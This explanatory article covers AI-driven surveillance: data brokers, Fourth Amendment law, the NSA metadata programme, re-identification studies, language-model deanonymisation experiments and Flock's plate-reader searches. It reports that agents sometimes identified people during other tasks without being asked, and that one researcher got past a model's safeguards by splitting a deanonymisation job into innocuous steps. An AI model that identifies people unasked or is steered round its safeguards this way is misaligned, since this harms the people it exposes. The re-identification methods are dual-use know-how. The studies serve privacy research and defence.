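# AI Surveillance from Commercial and Satellite Data, and Its Safeguards

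## The data, who holds it and the basic law

AI surveillance from commercial and satellite data is the use of machine learning to follow people through records that companies and sensors routinely produce. For example, a weather app collects a phone's location to show the local forecast, and a bank keeps a list of payments for its customers. Police forces and intelligence agencies can obtain many such records, and software can now read and combine them on a scale that analysts could not manage by hand. Police have solved robberies this way. Critics fear mass surveillance, which means collecting or analysing records about a whole population without suspecting each person, although people disagree about which practices the term covers.

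### The records and how agencies get them

Five kinds of record do most of the work.

| Stream | What one record holds | Who makes it | Usual ways an agency gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate images | Plate number, place, time, photograph of the vehicle | Police forces, businesses, neighbourhood groups | Its own cameras; sharing by other camera owners |
| App location | Coordinates, time, a code for the phone | App makers, Google, advertising firms | Warrant; purchase |
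| Payments | Payer, recipient, amount, time | Banks, card companies, money-transfer firms | Legal demand; reports that banks must file |
| Internet traffic | The network addresses at each end, time, sometimes content | Internet providers, network operators, websites | Legal demand; interception; purchase |
| Overhead images | A picture of an area at a given moment | Aircraft operators, satellite companies | Its own aircraft or satellites; purchase |

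A licence-plate reader is a camera with software that records each passing vehicle's plate, location and time as text. Police can immediately check the plate against a list of wanted plates, called a hot list. They can also store the record in case the car matters later. The time before the record is deleted is called the retention period.

Phones leave a much denser trail. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court ruling on phone location, Justice Kagan listed apps that depend on knowing where a phone is, including maps, ride-sharing, weather, fast food and fitness apps. Some of this data ends up for sale. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies, asked a panel of outside advisers to describe the market, and their report, ODNI (2022), traces how data reaches it. Many app makers include ready-made code from another company,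 which can collect data from the phone. Websites set cookies, small files that let advertisers recognise a browser. Auctions that sell advertising space while a page loads spread details about the person viewing it. On phones, these details often include an advertising identifier, a code the phone gives to apps so that advertisers can recognise the device.

Data brokers gather such data from many sources and sell it. Their product is called commercially available information, which means data about people that anyone, including a government agency, can buy. One broker, LexisNexis, advertises more than 84 billion records from over 10,000 sources. Brokers rarely deal with the people they describe, so few people know what a broker holds on them. The ODNI panel thought this had made an old assumption about public information outdated. Around 1981, when President Reagan signed the order that still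 governs US intelligence work, "public" information meant roughly the phone book and the newspaper, and a person could pay for an unlisted number. Far fewer people can now keep themselves out of a broker's files.

An agency can get a record by doing its own surveillance, compelling a company to hand the record over, buying it, or accepting it from a company that volunteers it. To compel a company, the agency can use a warrant or a subpoena, which is a legal demand that often needs no judge's approval in advance. The Department of Homeland Security has served hundreds of subpoenas on social media companies for details that identify users, according to Salon's *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech*. An agency may be able to get the same fact about the same person by one of these routes but not by another.

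### An invented day

Ruth Adler is a fictional resident of an American suburb. At 7:52 on a Tuesday morning, a plate reader photographs her car at the junction near her house. From 8:30 to 9:40, an app on her phone records its location inside a medical building. At 12:40 she pays $46 by card at a pharmacy, and at 9:15 that evening someone on her home internet connection visits a website for cancer patients.

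Each of these records reveals little on its own. The plate image places Ruth's car at a junction but does not establish who was driving. The location record contains a code and a set of coordinates, but no name. The bank has Ruth's name, the shop and the sum, but not what she bought. The internet provider can see which household reached the site and when, but it cannot tell who in the household was reading, and encryption usually hides which page they read.

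Joining records from different sources, such as these, is called data fusion. The phone passed the junction in the same minute as the car and is at the address on the car's registration at night, so it is almost certainly Ruth's. Finding out whom an unnamed record belongs to is called re-identification. The phone was in the pharmacy at 12:40, which fits the card payment. Some location services can even estimate height well enough to tell one floor of a building from another, and the third floor of this building is a cancer clinic. Together, the records give a name, a clinic, a pharmacy and a website, and the obvious conclusion is that Ruth has cancer.

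She may not be the patient. Perhaps she drove her father to his appointment, picked up his prescription and read about his illness in the evening. The four records fit both explanations equally well. A few more months of data might settle the matter, for example by showing that a second phone always travelled with hers on clinic days. Analysts call a person's routines and contacts, inferred from records over time, a pattern of life. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2024) warned that data people often regard as harmless on its own can raise serious privacy concerns when it is combined and analysts have good enough tools.

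### From records to suspects

Identifying a person from camera images takes five stages: collecting, detecting, linking, inferring, and then searching or alerting. Machine learning has changed some of these stages far more than others.

Collection still depends mostly on cameras, contracts and court orders. Machine learning affects collection indirectly, by making it worthwhile to keep material that nobody would have had time to read. Detection means turning a picture or recording into something a computer can sort, such as a plate number, the colour of a car or the words in a phone call. Recognition software now does this without a person looking or listening.

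Software for linking records used to look for the same identifier, such as a name or telephone number, in two databases. US immigration authorities have used a tool of this kind, from the company Palantir, to connect government files with commercial ones. Large language models can link records without a shared identifier by comparing the substance and style of what people wrote, as Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains. They can also process reports, transcripts and posts directly, whereas the older tools needed someone to sort the material into categories first.

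Inference uses the records to draw conclusions about things they don't state, such as where someone sleeps, what illness they have or how they vote. Language models can often guess a writer's politics from text that never mentions politics. The last stage is a search or an alert. In a search, an analyst puts a question to the data. An alert is a standing instruction, such as a hot list, to notify someone when the system finds a match. Analysts can now ask questions in ordinary English, including vague ones. One of Just Security's examples is a request for everyone in a dataset who is likely to join a protest against the immigration authorities.

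Language models can give wrong answers. Just Security cites OpenAI's caution that a 2023 model could be "confidently wrong in its predictions", and a study in which five language models overestimated their chance of being right by 20 to 60 per cent. Current models are much stronger than the 2023 one, so those figures are a poor guide to today's error rates. Analysts' incentive to trust the model is harder to attribute to old technology. They can expect blame for ignoring a correct warning, but often not for acting on a false one, so believing the model is safer for them.

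How much an error matters depends on where the search begins. If police already suspect Ruth, they can ask where her car went last Tuesday, and a judge can ask them why they suspect her. If they have a crime but no suspect, they may instead ask who was nearby. With a geofence warrant, they demand data on every phone near a place at a given time, and most of those phones will belong to bystanders. Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) reports that lawyers for Okello Chatrie, whom police found this way, compared the method to the general warrants of the eighteenth century, which they said let officials "search first and develop suspicions later". But police still need some way to find a robber they can't identify, and a geofence at least starts from a real crime at a known place and time, unlike a search for everyone with a certain trait.

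This last kind of search is the most dangerous because it can flag far more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose 10 people in a city of one million are planning an attack, and a system flags 99 per cent of plotters and one innocent person in a thousand. It will flag all or nearly all of the plotters, along with about 1,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a hundred will be right. If the police used the same system on a handful of people they already had good reason to suspect, it would make very few mistakes.

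### Warrants and the third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" by the government. Since the 1960s, courts have held that the government conducts a search whenever it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy, even if it doesn't enter anyone's house. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) divides this test into two parts: the person must actually expect privacy, and society must be willing to accept that expectation as reasonable.

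Police generally need a warrant from an independent judge or magistrate to search for evidence of a crime. They must show probable cause, which means a fair probability that the place they want to search holds evidence. The warrant must also specify the place to be searched and the things to be seized, so that officers cannot search at will. Exceptions include emergencies, consent and searches during an arrest.

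The gap is much larger for company records. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose constitutional privacy in what they hand to a company. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no protected privacy in cheques and deposit slips, because the customer had given them to the bank and taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials. By 2014 the doctrine covered much of ordinary life, including the websites people visit, the people they email, and their utility, banking and education records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment Third-Party Doctrine*.

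The third-party doctrine applies mostly to metadata, which is data about a communication, such as who took part, when and where, rather than what anyone said. Courts have applied the doctrine to the address line of an email but not to the body. Congress has protected some metadata by statute, for instance by requiring police to get a court order before they record the numbers a phone dials.

The doctrine depends on people sharing the information "voluntarily". A bank customer in 1976 could see what papers they were handing over. It is much less clear that someone who taps "allow" on a weather app has chosen to share a record of their movements, and the Supreme Court has refused to apply the doctrine to phone location data, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and again in *Chatrie*. Defenders of the doctrine answer that nobody has to turn such services on.

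The law protects Ruth's four records to very different degrees. *Miller* clearly covers her card payment. Her car was on a public road, and the Court held in 1983 that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements there, though it left open whether more sweeping tracking would be treated differently. The name of the website counts as metadata. Her phone's location history has the most protection because police now conduct a search when they demand it from Google, but federal agencies maintain that they can buy similar data without a warrant.

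### The phone-records programme

The public argument about metadata began with telephone records. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, started collecting Americans' call records in bulk on the president's authority. From May 2006 it did so under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or intelligence investigation. A secret court approved the orders and renewed them about every ninety days.

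Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*, told Congress how the NSA's phone records programme worked. Medine chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency. Every day, certain phone companies gave the NSA nearly all their call records, which showed the two numbers and the date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years. An analyst could search them only after one of 22 designated officials found a reasonable suspicion that a particular number, the "seed", had links to terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with that second group.

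If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single seed would bring in 100 numbers at the first step, 10,000 at the second and a million at the third. The programme combined both kinds of search. The NSA started from a suspect, but to trace the contacts it needed the records it had already collected on everyone else.

The Guardian revealed the programme in June 2013, using documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. A list of calls can reveal intimate details even though the NSA was not listening to the calls themselves. Human Rights Watch's *National Security Agency's Domestic Spying Program Needs to End Permanently* (2019) gives the examples of a call to a psychiatrist, a religious adviser or a rape hotline, where the number alone reveals most of what the conversation is about.

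Medine's board found no significant deliberate abuse, but also very little benefit. After classified briefings, it could not identify one case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The records did give investigators extra leads on people they already knew about and helped to show that some foreign plots had no American side, but the board judged that this largely duplicated the FBI's own work. The board also concluded that Section 215 had never authorised the programme, because records of virtually every call in the country could not all be "relevant" to an investigation in any meaningful sense of the word.

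Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015 with the USA Freedom Act. Under the replacement program, the NSA could obtain the records of a particular target and of numbers up to two steps away, according to POGO's *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*. The agency still collected 534 million call records in 2017, according to Valley News' *NSA's domestic spying program should end*. Section 215 expired on March 15, 2020, except for investigations already under way.

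The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, did not rule on the bulk programme until 2020, when it held in *United States v. Moalin* that the programme had broken the surveillance statute and might also have violated the Fourth Amendment. The four men who brought the challenge had been convicted of sending money to a Somali terrorist group, and the court upheld their convictions. Officials had publicly credited the phone records with helping to catch them, but the judges read the classified file and found that the case had not depended on those records.

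## Linking unnamed records to people: methods and experiments

Before companies sell or publish records about people, they often replace each name with a code. The code keeps each person's records together, so a buyer can see that a phone that was in an office on Monday was also in a church on Sunday, but not whose phone it is. Many uses of the data, and most re-identification, depend on having each person's records linked in this way.

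In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in a health-insurance dataset that contained no names. The dataset gave each patient's date of birth, sex and postal code, which the public voter register also listed, next to each voter's name. Sweeney later calculated that this combination is unique for 87 per cent of Americans. In *Anonymization*, a review of the field, Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024) call this matching a linkage attack. It works because almost no two people look the same once a dataset holds enough facts about each of them, so removing names from a data broker's files does little to protect the people in them. One of the review's more recent examples is a clergyman who reportedly resigned after someone identified him in location data from the dating app Grindr.

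### How many facts it takes

An analyst who knew nothing about Ruth Adler's car could still link her phone to her. Identifying one person among the roughly 340 million in the United States takes about 28 bits of information, where each bit is a yes-or-no answer that halves the number of candidates. Suppose the phone is usually in a district with 4,000 residents at night, and four of those residents work in the district where it is on weekdays. If only one of those four was at the clinic where the phone was on a certain Tuesday, the three locations together single out Adler.

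| What the phone's records show | People who still fit | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 340,000,000 | 0 |
| Nights in the home district | 4,000 | 16.4 |
| Weekdays in the work district | 4 | 10.0 |
| The clinic on that Tuesday | 1 | 2.0 |

The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the group has shrunk. The clinic visit adds only two bits because only four people were left. If the analyst had started with the visit, and 200 people in the country had been at that clinic that day, it would have provided nearly 21 bits. The home district would then have added fewer than 16, since people tend to use clinics near their homes. Overlapping facts together provide fewer bits than the sum of what each would provide alone.

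In real data, a combination of facts may fit thousands of people or only one. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, calculated that data carrying an average of 40 bits per person could identify 99 per cent of the world's population or only 45 per cent, depending on how unevenly the combinations are spread. They explain that a popular rule of thumb, that 28.2 bits are enough to identify anyone in the United States, assumes every combination is equally common.

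The figure of four people in the table is realistic. Golle and Partridge, in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, used US Census Bureau data on where 103 million workers lived and worked in 2004 to count how many people shared both a home area and a work area. For census tracts, which are about as populous as a ZIP code, the median worker belonged to a group of 21. About a quarter of workers were in a group of five or fewer, and one in twenty shared their pair of tracts with no one else. For census blocks, which in a city are often single street blocks, most workers had a unique pair. The bureau had replaced the real homes with synthetic ones that kept the overall pattern of commuting, so these figures are estimates.

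A record that could belong to only one person must still be linked to a name to identify that person. Golle and Partridge assumed that someone would eventually find a directory that made this link. In an earlier experiment they describe, Krumm used two weeks of GPS data from people's cars and could usually locate a driver's home to within 60 metres. But looking up the addresses in an online phone directory gave the right name for only a little over 5 per cent of the drivers. A police force with vehicle and property registers should do much better.

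### Methods of linking

Software can find a person's home and workplace by grouping their phone's location points into places where it stays for a while. The place where the phone spends most nights is probably home, and its usual weekday place is probably work. This method fails for night-shift workers and people who work at home. When it succeeds, an address register identifies the household, and the workplace helps to pick out the right member. Software can also match records from two periods by comparing the routines in them, which Gadotti and colleagues call a profiling attack. Ruth could therefore remain easy to find after resetting her phone's advertising identifier, because the phone would still be at her house overnight and travel to her office.

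Another method is to look for devices that travel together. Suppose a plate reader records a car at a junction while 60 phones pass in the same minute. At a second camera several miles on, perhaps five of those phones pass with the car again, some of them belonging to other drivers who took the same road. By the time a third camera records the car on another day, one phone may be left. Analysts can compare two phones in the same way to guess who lives or travels with whom. Strangers who catch the same train every morning will also match, so an unusual coincidence, such as a night at the same remote cottage, is much better evidence of a relationship than a hundred shared commutes.

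Databases are easier to join when they contain the same identifier. US immigration authorities have used a Palantir tool, FALCON-SA, for this, and it revealed previously unknown connections among people and organisations, according to Just Security. Such connections can run through several records. For example, a visa application and a stranger's money transfer may list the same telephone number, and the transfer may list an address where a third person keeps a car. Each step can go wrong, because phone companies reassign old numbers, many households can share a building, and clerks misspell names. Since 1969 statisticians have dealt with such errors by scoring how similar two records are and accepting a match only above some threshold. Later methods give more weight to rare details, since two records that share a rare surname are more likely to belong to the same person than two that share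 the name Smith.

### Phone traces and card payments

In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues measured how many points, each a known place and time, it takes to single out one person in phone records showing the movements of 1.5 million people. They drew random points from a person's record and checked whether anyone else in the dataset matched all of them. Gadotti and colleagues report that four points were enough for 95 per cent of people. An outsider might learn such points from social media posts that give a location, or by seeing the person make a call.

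De Montjoye and co-authors repeated the test in 2015 with three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. Each point was now the shop and day of a purchase. Four points were enough to single out 90 per cent of the cardholders. Knowing the rough price of each purchase raised the chance of singling someone out by 22 per cent on average. Women were slightly easier to single out than men, and people with high incomes were easier to single out than people with low incomes.

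They then made the data coarser to see how much protection this gave. At one very coarse setting, they replaced each shop with a group of 350 nearby shops, each day with a 15-day window, and each price with a band such as $5 to $16. Four points were then enough to single out fewer than 15 per cent of people, but ten points still singled out more than 80 per cent. Coarsening increased the number of points needed, but someone who follows a target for a few months can collect ten without much trouble.

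Both studies drew their points from the dataset itself, so the points always matched and the person was always in the data. But an investigator's information may contain errors, and the target may be missing from the data. In that case, a perfect match could be a stranger who went to the same places.

Researchers disagreed more about the effect of dataset size, since a pattern that is unique among a million people might be common among 60 million. The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam estimated that four points would single out only about 1 per cent of people in a dataset of some 20 million, and concluded that such large datasets preserved privacy. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested that claim on the phone records of a million people. El Emam's method treats everyone as either unique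 or identical to exactly one other person, and they proved that this always gives the lowest possible estimate. From a sample of 200,000 people, the method predicted that two points would single out 30 per cent of the full million, but the true figure was about 70 per cent.

Farzanehfar and colleagues estimated that four points would single out 93 per cent of people in a dataset of 60 million. They had no dataset of that size, so they used a statistical model. They also derived a minimum that depends on fewer assumptions. It was 22 per cent for four points, which would still be about 13 million people, and 87 per cent for five.

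Results also depend on how often phones report a location. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75 per cent of people in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, where many people rarely made calls. Adding more points raised the share to nearly 80 per cent at most. App data usually contains many more points than call records, so the Shenzhen figure is probably low for the phones that brokers track today.

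### Language models that identify writers

Computers can compare coordinates directly, but comparing what two people have written used to require a human reader, and few anonymous writers were worth an investigator's time. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could do this work. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent, a language model that can search the web by itself.

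The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. It correctly identified 67 per cent of all targets (its recall), and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these were easy targets, because people who link to their own LinkedIn page are not trying to hide.

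They also built a system for searching large collections of accounts, which works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises what each person's posts reveal, such as their job, city and interests.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar lists, and picks the 100 closest candidates.
3. One model chooses the likeliest of the 100, or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
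4. The stronger model rates its confidence, and the researchers keep only the matches above a chosen level.

The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to match them to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. With the confidence level set so that 99 per cent of its answers were right, the system correctly matched 45 per cent of the profiles. Comparing the lists of numbers alone matched only 4 per cent, so most of the matches depended on the models' reading and checking. An older statistical method matched 0.1 per cent, but it had been designed for film ratings and adapted to jobs and cities.

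Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, made a fairer comparison. They tested agents on the problem the older method was invented to solve, using film ratings that Netflix had released without names for a public competition. With the fewest ratings, the agents identified 79 per cent of people, against 56 per cent for the older method. Language models seem to be moderately better than older methods at matching tables of data, and far better at matching ordinary writing. Ko and colleagues also found that agents sometimes linked records to people during other tasks without being asked.

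People who have written more are much easier to match. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' film discussions into two sets and tried to match each user across them. At 90 per cent precision, they matched 3 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both sets, and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

All these searches covered far fewer people than live in a country. As the pool of Hacker News accounts grew from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90 per cent precision fell from 68 to 55 per cent. Lermen and colleagues extended this trend in a straight line on a logarithmic scale and predicted recall of about 45 per cent for a million accounts and 27 per cent for 100 million. Work by Rocher and colleagues gives reason to distrust such predictions. In one of their examples, a method identifies 99 per cent of people in a group of 100 and 80 per cent in a group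 of 1,000. A straight line would predict 61 per cent for a group of 10,000, but their model predicts 21 per cent. The model fitted hundreds of real accuracy curves much better than simple formulas did.

How fast accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows depends on the kind of clue. Rocher and colleagues forecast that an older system for recognising writing style would become much less accurate with more than 100 to 1,000 possible authors, but that a face-recognition system, given one photograph, would pick the right person out of the world's population 62 per cent of the time. The system that searched Hacker News relied mainly on what people wrote about and much less on their style, which may be why it still worked with 89,000 accounts.

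A second difficulty is that every LinkedIn profile in the test had a matching account in the pool. Most people have no Hacker News account, so any match the system gives for them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues examined this problem by adding 5,000 people with no match to a test on Reddit users. They calculated that their system would still reach 9 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. In a search for a million people, 100 would have a match, and the system would correctly identify nine of them. To keep 90 per cent precision, it could make only one false match among the other 999,900. A test on 5,000 people is far too small to establish an error rate of one in a million, so this result should carry little weight.

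The same group and others have also tried to identify people in a redacted dataset. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found 24 scientists who had mentioned published work and asked a model to search the web for it. The model found the right publication for six of them. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. A paper with several authors only narrows the search to those authors, but some of the six had described a thesis, which has one author. To get past the model's safeguards, Li divided the job into steps that each looked harmless.

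Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li objected that participants might reasonably have expected anonymity, since the interviewer told people in the general-workforce group that their answers would not be personally attributed to them.

Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the scientists and judged that it had identified nine correctly and two wrongly. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the real names, so in both experiments the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

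Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided this problem by using interviews whose subjects they knew. They had a model write 822 fictional interviews based on public facts about real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. They then removed the names and tested 15 combinations of models and settings. The best five named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of cases. The six strongest combinations with web access were right 89 to 97 per cent of the time when they reported high confidence, so a user could discard most errors without checking each answer.

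Three models identified 15 to 28 per cent of the subjects without web access, using only what they had learned in training. These were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no company can watch for misuse or refuse a request. With web access, the main difficulty was finding the right person. The models nearly always recognised that person once they appeared in the search results. When the models failed even though the right person was in the results, they named somebody else about four times in five. Police or a stalker acting on such an answer would harm an unrelated person.

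These figures describe people who had posted a lot about themselves online. Wen and Li also tried all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and could verify a match for only 43, or 3.4 per cent. The direct attempts used a small model, and a stronger one might well find more. But the difference between 3 and 48 per cent suggests that the amount of public information about a person matters at least as much as the model. All of these experiments used writing or film ratings, and none tested what an agent could do if it also had phone locations and payments, which an intelligence agency could give it.

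### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to publish less exact data. *YJMob100K*, a research dataset of 100,000 phone users in Japan, gives each location as a square 500 metres wide and each time as a half-hour slot. Farzanehfar and colleagues could still single out nearly everyone using areas of about one square kilometre, so these smaller squares offer little protection by themselves. The publishers also withheld the name of the city and the dates. This probably helps more, because somebody who knows that Ruth was at a certain station on 3 May cannot tell which square and time slot to check. If anyone worked out the city and the first date, that protection would be lost.

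Much coarser data does protect people. In Golle and Partridge's study, the median American worker was one of 34,980 people with the same home and work counties. But county-level data can't help a city plan bus routes or find congested streets. Some datasets may allow a better compromise. *Spatio-temporal techniques for user identification by means of GPS mobility data* describes three collections of GPS traces in which two points singled out nearly everyone, and finds that coarsening could make people in some of them indistinguishable from a group of others.

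Sweeney's own defense against the linkage attack was k-anonymity. The publisher first decides which facts an outsider might already know, such as age, sex and postal code. Each record must then match at least k − 1 others on those facts. With k = 4, Ruth's record would match at least three others. Publishers usually achieve this by replacing exact ages with ranges and deleting unusual records.

This can fail even when the publisher follows the rule. If all four people in Ruth's group visited the cancer clinic, anyone who knows she is in the group learns about her visit without working out which record is hers. Combining two releases can also single her out. One might group Ruth with three neighbours and the other with three colleagues, and she may be the only person in both groups. The publisher must also guess correctly what outsiders know, which is almost impossible for location records,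 because someone might know about any of the places a person has been.

Treating every fact as something an outsider might know avoids having to guess which ones they know, but it makes the data much less useful. Gadotti and colleagues cite the computer scientist Charu Aggarwal, who found that even k = 2, the weakest possible version of k-anonymity, badly damaged a dataset's usefulness once it had 10 to 15 such facts. A month of one phone's movements contains hundreds of them.

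Redacting text has the same problem. Wen and Li tested several methods on 143 of their interviews, choosing ones in which at least one model had already identified the subject. Software that masked names of people, places and organisations lowered average accuracy from 75 to 62 per cent, and at least one model still identified the subject in 85 per cent of the interviews. An ordinary description of a job, a project and a span of years was often enough to identify someone. Replacing true details with false ones lowered accuracy to 34 per cent, but it also filled the interviews with errors, and some models treated the contradictions as transcription mistakes. Instructing the models not to identify anyone lowered accuracy to 22 per cent. That may help against accidental identification, but somebody who wants the name will leave the instruction out.

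Many researchers have therefore given up on releasing individual records safely and prefer to publish statistics. Statistics can also leak. If a database reports that 12 residents of a district visited a clinic, and that 11 residents other than Ruth did, then Ruth went. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. Formally, take any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

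Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing Ruth can make any result only slightly more or less likely. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.11, so no result becomes more than 11 per cent likelier because of her. Unlike k-anonymity, this guarantee holds whatever else an outsider knows about Ruth.

This protection makes counts less accurate. A standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, which here is 10. A true count of 12 clinic visitors might come out as 3 or 25, which is useless, while a count of 12,000 commuters would hardly change. Each additional count also weakens the protection. Ten such counts together guarantee only ε = 1, which lets Ruth's presence make a result up to 2.7 times as likely.

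Differential privacy hides individual movements, so it suits a transport planner who needs to know how many people cross a bridge but not a detective who wants to know where one car went. An agency that buys or demands data to follow individuals will want the records themselves. Privacy then depends on how long anyone keeps those records, who may search them and what reason they must give.

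## Licence-plate readers: the Flock network and its AI searches

Older licence-plate readers cost too much for most American police departments to install in large numbers. Flock Safety, founded in 2017, rents out cheaper solar-powered cameras and keeps its customers' images in one searchable system. It now has the largest network of fixed readers in the United States. Cities, courts and Congress are debating how long police should keep the records and what reason they should need to search them.

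Three residents of San Jose, California, sued the city over its Flock cameras in April 2026. The Institute for Justice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes in detail how the cameras work and who uses them. The institute is a libertarian law firm that wants judges to restrict the cameras, but many of the complaint's figures come from the city's own records.

### From photograph to search

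Flock cameras photograph passing cars. Software reads the plate number and records it with the time and place. It also records the car's make, type and colour, and details such as a roof rack or a bumper sticker. Flock has marketed this description as a "Vehicle Fingerprint". Police can use it when a witness remembers a white van with a ladder on top but not the plate.

The system then checks the plate against hot lists, which typically cover stolen cars, missing people and people with open arrest warrants, and alerts the police if it finds a match. The ACLU of South Dakota quotes a Flock announcement that companies can also add vehicles to shared hot lists, so that every subscriber gets an alert the next time a camera detects the car.

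Ruth's car isn't on any list, but her record still goes into the database, where it normally stays for 30 days. The record doesn't include her name, but an officer can get that by looking up the plate in the government's vehicle register.

During those 30 days, an officer can search for the car by its full or partial plate, by its features, by uploading a picture, or by typing a description such as "Bobcat skid steer on trailer". The results can appear on a map of everywhere the cameras recorded the car. A search can also cover other agencies' cameras. Each customer chooses whether to share its records with agencies nationwide, in its own state, within a certain distance, or only with those it names. Customers that share less also see less of other customers' data, which gives police departments a reason to share widely. Home Depot and Lowe's have Flock readers in their car parks, and Flock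 encourages such private customers to pass their records to the police.

### The size of the network

According to the San Jose complaint of April 2026, the network had more than 90,000 plate readers in over 5,000 communities. By September the figure usually cited was more than 120,000 cameras, which *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network* (Figueroa, 2026) attributes to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The two counts may not cover the same kinds of camera, so the difference isn't a reliable measure of growth. Flock says its customers record more than 20 billion plates a month. That is about 57 scans a month for every person in the country, according to the ACLU's testimony to a Senate hearing, *Statement of Chad A. Marlow* (Marlow, 2026).

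San Jose started with four cameras at one junction in 2021. It had 149 by the end of 2023 and 474 by April 2026, at a cost of about $1.3 million a year. The cameras took over 360 million pictures in 2024, or about a million a day. About 900,000 of those pictures, or a quarter of one per cent, set off a hot-list alert, though one wanted car can cause many alerts.

Between 1 July and 9 December 2025, officials searched San Jose's records nearly 2.5 million times, more than 15,000 times a day. The city's police ran about 130,000 of those searches, or 5 per cent. The rest came from other agencies, nearly 300 of which have access. Many were presumably statewide searches by officers with no particular interest in San Jose, but each one still searched the records of San Jose drivers' movements.

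Flock Safety and the plaintiffs disagree about how much these records reveal of a person's life. *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025), Flock's legal defence of its product, argues that the cameras take still pictures at fixed points, cover a small fraction of a city's roads and can't show who was driving. The plaintiffs generated over 50,000 typical routes through San Jose and found that the vast majority passed at least one of the cameras, and most of those passed two or more. Both claims can be true, because San Jose put its few hundred cameras on main roads, at motorway ramps and at the entrances to the city, where they can record most journeys while covering few streets.

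### What AI adds

Plate reading is old technology, but newer software makes it practical to search the records without knowing which car to look for. A "convoy" search finds vehicles that cameras have often seen near a particular car, much as the earlier method of matching phones finds people who travel together. A "multi-geo" search lists vehicles that visited several places of interest. Police can use it to find cars that were near all three petrol stations in a series of robberies, but they could also use it to find cars that were near three protests.

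404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People Not Cars* reports that officers have searched for people by typing descriptions such as "person wearing orange vest and construction hat", sometimes mentioning a target's race or signs of political affiliation. Flock Safety maintains that its plate readers "cannot be queried to find people". That may be true of the plate readers, since 404 Media found the ability only in some of the company's cameras, but pedestrians can't easily tell which kind of camera they are passing.

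A newer product, OS Investigate, could let police search for people by how they move, without starting from a plate, a name or a crime, according to a WIRED investigation summarised in *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026). Its AI can use 45 tools, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Flock is Secretly Building a Powerful New Prompt-Based AI Tool for Police*. They give it access to plate scans, arrest records, case files, emergency-call logs and commercial databases that contain Social Security numbers. An officer could start with a pattern of driving and finish with a name, a home address and a list of relatives, using one product for the kind of data fusion that identified Ruth.

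### Flagging suspicious journeys

Software can also flag drivers no one has searched for. One Flock feature, Multi-State Insights, alerts police when cameras detect suspect vehicles in several states. Greenwood (2026), in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*, reports that Flock intended it to uncover patterns linked to drug and human trafficking and organised shoplifting. Police have also used other companies' data this way. A Forbes article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Watches Millions of Cars and Tells Cops* describes a county police force that searched 1.6 billion plate records from across New York State and singled out one man's grey Chevrolet by its driving pattern.

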